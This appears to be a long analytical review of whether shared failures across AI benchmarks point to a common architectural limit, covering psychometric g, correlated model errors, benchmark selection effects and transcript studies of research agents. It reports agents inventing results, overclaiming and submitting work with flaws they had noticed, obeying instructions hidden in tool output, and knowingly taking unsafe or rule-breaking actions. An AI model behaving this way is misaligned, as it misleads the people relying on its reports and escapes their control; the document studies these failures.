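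Epoch AI treats the small Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the Claude models in the data, from 2024 and 2025, were strong in that area without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller open models. Model size had a strong effect on the general factor but almost none on the factor specific to a test of instruction following. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on that specific factor and lower on the factor for a test of informal reasoning. The tuning was not randomly assigned, so this is an association, but it looks more like separate abilities than a single one.

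Epoch AI also proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that its questions have not leaked into the training data, and checking whether it correlates with the general component. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Such a benchmark might resemble Haznitrama and colleagues' picture version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test used in human intelligence research. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. However, the 0.87 figure comes from six models, and the whole experiment included only ten.

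Low scores on research benchmarks could have different causes in the deep and contingent worlds, though neither world requires a limit in the architecture. In the deep world, the low scores could all reflect a single deficit. In the contingent world, they could mean that no developer had yet paid for the relevant training, and an improvement on one benchmark would do little for the others.

### A general factor without a general cause

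Psychologists have argued for a century about whether g causes the correlations between test scores or only summarizes them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of scores on a set of tests, from psychological g, a capacity that would explain why the scores correlate. Two models of human intelligence show how psychometric g can exist without psychological g.

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson published a sampling model in which the mind contains many small, independent elements and each test draws on many of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. Suppose there are 1,000 elements with equal variance, and each test adds up a random 60% of them. Two tests then share about 360 of the 600 elements that each uses, so they correlate at about 360/600 = 0.6. For ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for about (1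 + 9 × 0.6)/10 = 64% of the variance, well within the range reported for AI models.

This example involves no general ability, and only about six of the 1,000 elements (0.6¹⁰ of them) are used in all ten tests. For a research agent, the elements might be skills such as reading an error message, keeping track of units or noticing that a file is empty. Each skill would matter to many benchmarks but few would matter to all of them, and a factor analysis would still find a strong general factor.

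The second model involves no overlap at all. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated because they help each other to grow. A larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, and better reasoning makes new words easier to learn. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, as *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, where similar equations describe species that benefit one another. Ability xᵢ grows at the rate

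dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The first term is the growth of ability i without the others, at a speed set by aᵢ and up to a limit Kᵢ (here a property of the ability, not the number of benchmarks). The second is the growth added by the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of ability j's effect on ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

If two abilities help each other with strength 0.5, a person whose limits are both 4 ends up with 8 and 8. Someone whose first limit is 10 and whose second is still 4 ends up with 16 and 12, so the higher first limit raises the second ability by half. If the limits vary independently from person to person, with equal variance, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8.

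Language models might develop in a similar way if, for example, training on code improved their mathematics and vice versa. Final scores alone could not show whether this had happened. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* describes statistical models based on the same idea, in which abilities influence one another directly and no hidden variable is needed. To test whether skills improve one another or share a common cause, researchers would have to train a language model on one skill and measure the effect on others.

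### Release dates and model size

Newer models are better at almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two abilities are unrelated except that both improve over time. Each equals a shared trend T, with variance 4 across all models, plus its own independent noise, with variance 1. Each ability then has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. Among models released on the same date, T is constant and only the noise differs, so the correlation is 0. With ten such abilities, the first principal component would account for 82% of the variance across all models, but only 10% among models released on the same date.

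The range of release dates among the tested models affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate, as Epoch AI warns about its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and could rank some of them differently than other benchmarks do.

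Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove the trend by fitting each benchmark's scores to release date and analysing the residuals. In Krakauer's data, release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark, and removing the trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%. If release date were all the five benchmarks had in common, the share should have fallen to between 20% and about 40%, allowing for chance in so small a sample. Zhu's estimate fell by 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7. With one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting, the fall was 24.1 points. The trend seems to explain only part of the general factor, although Krakauer's straight-line fit may not have removed all of the trend.

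Zhu also points out that the trend reflects real progress. Later models have better data and training, so removing the trend removes the effect of those improvements along with any coincidental effects of timing.

Differences in model size could explain what remains after the adjustment. Krakauer also analysed models released within a few months of one another, found that a single component still dominated, and regards this as the best evidence that the general factor is more than a statistical effect. But models released together can differ greatly in size. Krakauer's data include Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the small, medium and large models that Anthropic launched together, which would tend to rank in the same order on most tests. Kearns found that the dominant factor in scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu's account of that work,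 adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

Model size is a real cause, unlike a coincidence of dates, and developers choose it. To the extent that the general factor reflects size and training, a low value means that a model is small or had less training, which is nearly the opposite of a limit that no training could remove.

### What correlations can show about architecture

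Krakauer comes closest to an architectural explanation. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Some of the negative correlations appeared both in models from 2023 to early 2024 and in models from later in 2024. Krakauer concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, and that the stable trade-offs probably reflect "genuine computational dissociations in the transformer architecture".

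Most of this pattern follows arithmetically from subtracting the first component. After the subtraction, the weighted sum of each model's leftover scores must be zero, so a model above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. When K benchmarks have similar weights and similar leftover variance, the average leftover correlation is about −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer's average of −0.24 is almost exactly what one would expect without any trade-offs.

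A few of the individual correlations are much stronger. The correlation between GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was about −0.75 in both periods. But this could also happen if scores are levelling off on the easy test and starting to rise on the hard one. The 39 models are also all transformers, so there is no other kind of network for comparison, and a stable pattern could just as well come from the training data or the benchmarks as from the architecture.

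A more basic problem is that strong correlations are not evidence of a shared ceiling. Correlations reflect only differences between models and, as in the earlier example of the faulty scaffold, do not depend on how high the scores are. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, its correlations would be undefined because the scores would have no variance, and the analyst would have to drop the benchmark. If a limit held every model close to the same low score, the remaining differences would be mostly noise, which would weaken that benchmark's correlations.

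Hardy and colleagues' analysis of why leaderboard scores differ has the same problem. The type of network accounted for about 4% of the variance, and who submitted the model accounted for more than twice as much. Differences between these networks evidently had little effect on the scores, but nearly all of them were transformers, so this result is not evidence of what a transformer cannot do.

### Models that make the same mistakes

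Researchers can study shared failures more directly by comparing models' individual answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they came from different companies.

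Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two models that both give the right answer to a question with a faulty answer key would count as making the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy. It extends an older one called error consistency,

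k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy should agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers.

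*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares an author with Kim and colleagues' work, argues that such results depend on what one expects from independent models. Its main example is question difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, with no other connection between them. Both have an accuracy of 60%, so the formula predicts that they will agree on 52% of questions. They would actually agree on 70%, because both tend to succeed on the easy half and fail on the hard half. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in two leaderboard datasets, including the one behind Kim and colleagues' 60% figure, the excess agreement shrank considerably and in some cases became slightly negative.

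This result is inconclusive because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When they used only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement between them, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect the similarity. Shared failures of research agents are ambiguous in the same way. A task that every agent fails may be hard or broken, or it may expose a weakness they all share. Having people attempt the task would help, since their answers do not depend on how the models were built.

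Correlated errors also reduce the effective number of models in a study. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Hardy and colleagues warn that many of their 4,000 leaderboard entries are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are. Zhu's 96 configurations come from 89 distinct models.

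For models from different developers, the figures are less certain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and because all three models share the same outcomes, their errors can correlate even when their forecasts don't. If half the events happened and two models made unrelated guesses with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86. The formula for the effective number therefore requires the correlation that remains after allowing for the questions themselves. If that were 0.5 for eight research agents, they would count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a failure that recurred in all eight would be much weaker evidence than eight independent failures.

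Even a reliable figure would not establish the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human ratings and the transformer design as possible reasons why models make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, but open models with the same architecture are often fine-tuned versions of the same trained network, so they share training as well. Testing a different architecture trained on similar data would better separate the two effects. In a preliminary analysis of Mamba, an architecture without attention, Goel and colleagues concluded that switching to such a design may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. If that holds up, the transformer is not the main reason for the shared errors.

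## Surveys that report the same failures across many benchmarks

Scores do not show what an agent did before it failed, so benchmark designers often publish an analysis of the errors they saw. Several teams have combined these analyses to look for recurring failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and finds much the same problems in many of them. This pattern could come from a limit that the models share or from how researchers choose papers, tasks and categories.

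### Six clusters of failure

The synthesis dates from July 2026 and covers papers from 2023 onwards. A paper qualified if it introduced a benchmark with a quantitative analysis of errors, classified failures after people had read the agents' records, or examined whether an existing benchmark measures what it should. Albayaydh and colleagues left out papers that reported only a leaderboard score. They call their work a narrative synthesis and did not follow a preregistered protocol.

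They listed every error category named in the 27 papers, more than sixty in all, and merged overlapping ones until six clusters remained. Some papers count towards more than one cluster.

| Cluster | Papers mainly about it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 | Models invent a missing parameter instead of asking the user for it |
| Planning under constraints | 5 | GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan for 0.6% of the trips in TravelPlanner |
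| Long tasks | 6 | Web agents that succeed 40–50% of the time on short tasks fall below 10% on long ones |
| Coordination between agents | 2 | Agents in a team get ambiguous roles or pass on incomplete information |
| Safety and security | 2 | GPT-4 obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output in about 24% of cases |
| Validity of measurement | 4 | Weak tests and leaked solutions inflated scores on SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks |

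Albayaydh and colleagues argue that failures compound as tasks get longer, faster than a constant error rate would predict. They cite measurements published in March 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models then succeeded nearly 100% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than four hours. But a constant error rate could produce these figures. Four hours contain sixty four-minute stretches, and an agent that gets through each stretch 96% of the time gets through all sixty about 9% of the time (0.96⁶⁰). At 99% per stretch, it would get through all sixty about 55% of the time, so whether a constant error rate can explain the results depends on how close to 100% the success rate on short tasks was.

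They attribute this to agents rarely recovering from an early mistake. But an agent that never recovers would follow exactly this curve even if its error rate were constant. A steeper decline would require the error rate to rise during the run. A study they cite of long coding sessions provides better evidence of such a rise, since agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls.

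Multiplying success rates may also explain part of another pattern in the synthesis, that agents can do the parts of a task but not the whole. An agent that meets each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time will meet all ten only 0.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4's result on TravelPlanner. A very low score on the whole task therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has a separate difficulty combining skills.

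Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that scaffolding helps unevenly. Splitting work among several agents often helped little, and in a study of ten agents, neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped. On TravelPlanner, though, stronger reasoning models raised the success rate to about 10%, and adding external software that formally checks the plans raised it to about 65%, so most of the failure there was not due to a deficit in the model itself.

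The synthesis does not attribute the shared failures to the underlying neural network. It describes some clusters as needing "qualitatively different architectural solutions", but its history of agent architectures is mostly about ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. Albayaydh and colleagues leave open whether the trouble with combining skills comes from generating text one token at a time or from current training objectives.

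### Safety benchmarks with common patterns and conflicting rankings

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, May 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, and describes patterns that recur across them. Agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. On several benchmarks, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. Li and colleagues took these patterns from the benchmark designers and say they did not verify them, but they consider the agreement between benchmarks noteworthy.

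Researchers compared twelve models on four benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks ranked them similarly. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether they obey instructions planted in the data they read, and ODCV-Bench measures whether they break rules to meet a performance target. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench and tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

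The InjecAgent ranking, one of the four, contains almost no information because ten of the eleven models scored exactly zero. The benchmarks also test different risks, so there was no strong reason to expect them to rank the models in the same order. Still, the rankings were not just noise, since within AgentDojo they were similar across four simulated workplaces, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

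Agents can behave unsafely on all four benchmarks even when the benchmarks rank them differently on safety. A weakness shared by all the models would fit these results, but so would several unrelated weaknesses grouped under a broad label such as "unsafe action".

### How surveys can produce agreement

Broad labels are hard to avoid when researchers group errors after reading about them. Albayaydh and colleagues merged "hallucinated function names" from one paper with "incorrect function-call counts" from another, reasoning that both are failures to identify the right tool. But calling a real function too many times is a different mistake from calling one that does not exist. A team free to merge more than sixty categories could probably find a few groups that span many papers, regardless of what the agents had done.

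They are reassured that several of the papers had independently drawn similar distinctions. But they built their clusters from those papers' categories, so some resemblance was inevitable. One match also looks mistaken, the link between their cluster on the validity of measurement and the "verification failures" in MAST, a classification of failures in teams of agents. There, the term covers agents that accept faulty work or stop too early, which has little to do with whether a benchmark's scores are trustworthy. Authors also borrow terms from earlier papers, and two research teams using the same list of possible errors will tend to report the same errors.

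The evidence also overlaps. The synthesis's headline figures for both planning and hidden instructions come from tests of GPT-4, so the agreement between those two clusters is partly a result of testing the same model. The two reviews share sources, including InjecAgent and ToolEmu, a test of agents with simulated tools. Li and colleagues cite three benchmarks for the claim that agents knowingly take unsafe actions. Two members of this group were also on the team that produced one of those benchmarks, ODCV-Bench.

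Many of the results are also old. The synthesis describes METR's findings from March 2025 as applying to "current frontier models", yet it reports that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown nearly fivefold by July 2026. For coding, the synthesis puts the top systems of 2026 at 50–60% or above on SWE-bench Verified, but *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, from The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Albayaydh and colleagues do give a section to improvements, mainly in single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding.

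These surveys do not count the benchmarks on which researchers looked for a failure and did not find it. Without that count, "recurs across benchmarks" could mean that a failure appears nearly everywhere or only in the few places where somebody checked. Many benchmarks are also now easy for models, and researchers are unlikely to publish new error analyses of those. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the best models' scores were so close together that the benchmark could barely separate them.

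### Selection for difficulty

Designers have good reason to choose tasks that current models fail, since a benchmark that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) documents this selection in detail. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam, which has 2,500 academic questions on subjects from chemistry to Biblical Hebrew. Before submitting a question, an expert had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also had to be tried on o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. The team logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

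Eight models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% in the first results, from early 2025. Phan and colleagues describe these low scores as "partially by design".

A simple calculation shows how much selection alone can do. Suppose that a model's success rate differs from task to task and is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its average is 1/2. A designer tries each task once and keeps the ones the model fails. A task with success rate p survives with probability 1 − p, so the expected success rate on a fresh attempt at the surviving tasks is

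∫ p(1 − p) dp / ∫ (1 − p) dp = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the designer keeps only tasks that the model failed k times in a row, the expected rate is 1/(k + 2). For three failures, that is 1/5.

If five teams in unrelated fields each build a benchmark from tasks that the model has failed three times, it will score about 20% on all five, although it would score 50% on a random sample of tasks from any of the fields. The shared rule for choosing tasks is enough to explain the five low scores, without a common limit. The model would also seem to improve from 0% during screening to 20% afterwards without having changed. Phan and colleagues similarly warn that small gains close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

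Choosing tasks that one model does badly on can lower other models' scores too. If a second model had the same success rate as the first on half the tasks and an unrelated rate on the rest, it would average 1/5 on the first half and 1/2 on the second, or 35% overall. Grok 2 was not among the models used to screen Humanity's Last Exam, but it scored only 3.0% on it. Models often fail on the same questions, so a test that several models do badly on will usually be hard for other models from the same period.

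Screening does not fully explain the low scores. If success rates had been evenly spread before screening, the expected score after six failures in a row would be 1/8, or 12.5%. The four screening models for which Phan and colleagues report results scored between 2.3% and 7.8% on the text-only questions. Most of the questions were therefore probably very hard for these models even before screening, as expected when specialists set out to write difficult questions.

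Selecting tasks that a model has already failed can also make a real weakness look more important than it is. Suppose the model always fails one task in ten because it loses track of its goal, and its success rates on the other nine are spread evenly as before. This weakness would cause about 18% of its failures on a random sample of tasks. On tasks it has already failed three times, the share doubles to about 36%, because the selection keeps every task that triggers the weakness but only a quarter of the others. Several teams could then correctly report goal loss as a leading cause of failure on their own benchmarks but overstate how often it matters in ordinary work.

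Epoch AI suspects that published benchmarks tend to get more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, a survey that looks for well-known benchmarks with detailed error analyses would start from an unusually difficult set.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have since risen a great deal. In August 2026, the top entry on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was Claude Fable 5 with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%, both on the 2,158 text-only questions. The highest attainable score may be well below 100%, since Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with about 15% of the official answers. Scores on other deliberately difficult benchmarks have risen faster. The model announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.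 The low scores that a survey could have listed for several such tests in early 2025 would have been a poor guide to what models could do a year and a half later.

### Candidate limits and stricter coding

Surveys can still find connections that a single study would miss. TravelPlanner reported that agents lost sight of the whole trip while working on one part of it, and another study found that web agents forgot their original objective and went round in loops. Neither study alone could show that the problem extends beyond its own domain. Likewise, models in tests of tool use invent missing parameters, and agents in ToolEmu act on unwarranted assumptions when instructions are incomplete. These failures are similar, although the first looks like a problem of competence and the second like one of safety. Each of these parallels suggests a possible limit that researchers could test directly.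 For research agents, they could next look for the same behaviour in the failures that Fei and colleagues classified.

A survey can also show what existing benchmarks don't test. Li and colleagues found no benchmark designed mainly to measure robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords its instructions. They also found none that checks whether an agent forgets a safety rule when its scaffold shortens a long conversation.

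Better rules for classifying failures would make it easier to judge which ones deserve an experiment. Reviewers could define each failure before reading the papers, then mark every benchmark as "found", "looked for and not found" or "not looked for". If 12 of 19 benchmarks report goal loss and the other seven never tested for it, the failure appeared in every benchmark that tested for it. If the other seven did test for it and found nothing, the rate is 12 in 19, and comparing the two groups might show what triggers the failure.

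Ulurmak and Kurban already follow some stricter rules. They recorded why they excluded 16 of the 389 studies they assessed in full, and they kept the dataset version and test conditions with each result where available. They also label findings that rest on a single model family. They judge a claim by whether studies found the same problem under comparable conditions and whether later work contradicts it, rather than by counting papers for and against it. A survey of agent failures would also need to record the scaffold and which models the designers used to screen the tasks.

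It should also date each result by when the model ran, because publication can come much later. Humanity's Last Exam first appeared in January 2025, but its journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), came out in *Nature* a year later. When counting how many models share a failure, it should treat several results from one model as one case.

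Finally, two people should code the papers separately and report how often they agree beyond chance. Albayaydh and colleagues included only failure classifications that reported such a figure, but they give none for their own merging of sixty categories into six. Li and colleagues had one author assign the risk categories, then used three language models to check for mistakes. The checks produced no suggested changes for 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues caution that this probably overstates reliability because the models were given the original answers.

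## Transcript and case studies of research agents

A team that reads the full records of agent runs can apply one set of definitions to every agent and compare what each agent did with what it reported. Surveys, by contrast, have to reconcile error categories that different teams invented. Four studies from 2026 read full records, ranging from two six-day projects to 800 runs of a few hours each. Their findings overlap, but they are weaker evidence of a deficit in the models than some of the papers suggest.

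### 800 runs and 45 kinds of failure

To build the AutoResearchEval benchmark, Fei and colleagues started with 5,878 published papers. A language model extracted from each paper what the field already believed, what remained unexplained and what the paper concluded. The agent gets the background and the open question but not the conclusion. After filtering, 100 tasks remained in seven fields, including geophysics, chemistry and medicine. Seventy are open-ended, and the other 30 have a numerical target, such as the accuracy of the best published method.

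An agent works alone for up to four hours. It forms a hypothesis, searches the literature, runs experiments, analyses the results, writes a report and reviews it. Eight pairings of model and scaffold each attempted all 100 tasks, which produced 800 trajectories averaging 92 steps.

Experts read complete trajectories without a checklist and noted every failure they saw. They grouped these notes into 45 patterns and assigned each pattern to one of four root causes: claims that lack support in the agent's own files, shallow or inflexible reasoning, lapses of scientific integrity, and engineering faults. Three experts then labelled 50 trajectories and refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa has the same form as error consistency, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

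For the full set, Fei and colleagues used an automated judge, Claude Opus 5 running under Claude Code, which could read the logs, code, data and report from each run and rerun suspicious calculations. On the 50 trajectories that the experts had labelled, its kappa with them was 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for root causes. The same model scored only 0.53 and 0.62 when it saw just the transcript and answered in a single call. The full judge still disagreed with the experts on 7.9% of decisions, or three to four of the 45 patterns in a typical run.

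The judge found 12,712 failures, about 16 per run. Only 7.9% were engineering faults. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and submitted the work anyway. Fei and colleagues call this uncorrected self-awareness. For example, one agent reported that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% less error than a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but it left the 22.4% figure in the opening lines of the abstract.

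The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the judge found each of seven patterns. "Circular validation" means testing a claim in a way that cannot fail, for instance on data that the agent generated to fit the claim.

| Model and scaffold | Flaw found but not fixed | Over-claiming | Conclusion unsupported by method | Code differs from stated method | Circular validation | Invented or untraceable sources | Invented results |
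|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 82 | 77 | 75 | 74 | 68 | 19 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 84 | 86 | 80 | 63 | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 87 | 72 | 81 | 82 | 72 | 16 | 29 |
| GLM 5.2, Claude Code | 84 | 72 | 72 | 70 | 64 | 13 | 6 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 84 | 81 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 23 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Claude Code | 92 | 80 | 77 | 87 | 69 | 25 | 36 |
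| GPT-5 mini, Codex | 87 | 69 | 73 | 54 | 66 | 61 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini CLI | 60 | 88 | 81 | 72 | 74 | 37 | 23 |

### Does the deficit lie in the model?

Fei and colleagues conclude that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking results against evidence, revising those that fail the check and questioning the approach taken. They attribute this lack to the model. They also write that running one model under several scaffolds separates the model's failures from the scaffold's, but they ran each of their eight models under only one scaffold.

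Among the six pairs that share Claude Code, invented results turned up in 3 runs for the two Claude models and 36 for Qwen3.7 Max. The scaffold, tasks and judge were the same, so this difference must come mainly from the models. The similar rates of overclaiming are harder to attribute. Overclaiming varied only between 72 and 86 runs across the six pairs, so its cause is probably something they have in common. That could be a weakness of all six models, the scaffold, the instructions, the four-hour limit or the judge.

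Overclaiming, unsupported conclusions and circular validation were common under all three scaffolds, so nothing peculiar to Claude Code is needed to explain them. This evidence is limited, because the scaffolds are much alike and none of them forces an agent to fix a flaw it has reported. Invented or untraceable sources appeared in 13 to 25 runs for the Claude Code pairs, compared with 61 for GPT-5 mini under Codex and 37 for Gemini 3.5 Flash under Gemini CLI. The difference could come from the scaffolds or from the models, since GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash both belong to their developers' cheaper lines. Separating the two effects would require running every model under every scaffold.

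The instructions may explain much of the most common pattern. The prompt printed in the paper includes instructions to reread the finished report as a sceptical reviewer, append a review that names the weakest point, and state what evidence would change the verdict, but no instruction to revise the report. An agent that follows these instructions exactly, and reviews well enough to find a serious flaw, will therefore leave that flaw in the report. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing in the system requires the review to change the report". A conscientious scientist would fix the flaw without being told, so the result is some evidence about the models' initiative, but weak evidence that they are unable to revise.

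Some of the tasks also make the failures that the judge found more likely. One is based on a paper about building a virtual cell with AI, and another on a survey article about detecting anomalies in time series, but the prompt always requires a computed value with a unit. Fei and colleagues excluded papers that depend on laboratory work or private data, but the easiest way for an agent with four hours and no suitable dataset to produce a number is still to simulate the data. In one run, an agent simulated 400 farmers and set private buyers to pay less reliably than cooperatives, then reported that the private buyers excluded more farmers.

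The judge also had a quota to meet: its analysis of a run normally had to list at least 28 problems, with a minimum for each stage of the research. An automatic check rejected any analysis that fell short, and the judge then had to list at least five more problems than before. Not every problem became a recorded failure, and the judge also had to describe what the agent did well, but even a nearly flawless run would have received a long list of faults. The quota probably helps explain why the totals are so close together, from 14 failures per run for Opus 4.8 to 18 for Qwen3.7 Max.

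The agreement with experts makes it somewhat less likely that the problems were invented. However, the experts used the same rubric, and Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern. They consider the judge less reliable on patterns that depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning, and they single out a category that includes uncorrected self-awareness.

Fei and colleagues' discussion of remedies is also hard to reconcile with the claim about models. They suggest that a system could refuse a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it named, and that many unsupported claims would disappear if agents had to compare their reports with their files. The failure they expect to depend on the model is an agent not recognising the limits of what it knows, as when it never considers a second hypothesis. The patterns they list under that heading account for only about 7% of all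 recorded failures. Any failures that the suggested changes removed would not be model-level deficits, but they did not test the changes.

### Two unpublished papers

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues avoid several of these problems. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as a human team without seeing the team's paper. The agents had six days instead of four hours, their instructions called for repeated review and revision, and human experts graded the results.

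One paper, which the team calls Personas, is about whether changes to a language model's weights can be used to measure and control its character traits. The other is about TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when the network became less accurate on new data, but not when the data had changed without hurting accuracy. An author of each paper reviewed the agent's work using a conference review form.

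| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents coped well with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but the only obstacle of that kind was a bug in OpenClaw, which the team fixed. Kirgis and colleagues trace the rejections to five other failings:

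- Judgement: the agents drew broad conclusions from small, synthetic or hand-picked data.
- Creativity: when reviewers attacked the design of a study, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims and left the design as it was.
- Backtracking: the TabPFN agent tried and dropped six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that none could work. It never returned to the search, although 110 hours remained.
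- Awareness of resources: one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- Instruction drift: both papers broke the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given.

The second of these resembles uncorrected self-awareness, and the prompt cannot fully explain it. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts about fifteen times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly to minor points and gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had rated their early drafts more favourably. But because the internal reviewer rejected every draft, nobody knows whether it could have recognised a good paper, and an author who always gets the same verdict learns little about which changes help.

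The human grades are also open to bias, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. The Personas reviewer remarked in a side comment that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper". That might be fair, but an independent answer to an open question could miss the point of someone else's paper and still be good. The more specific objections, such as that an agent generalised from a handful of failed attempts, do not depend on the reviewer's preferred approach. Other experts can check them for the TabPFN and Personas papers once all the material is public.

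### What one repeat adds

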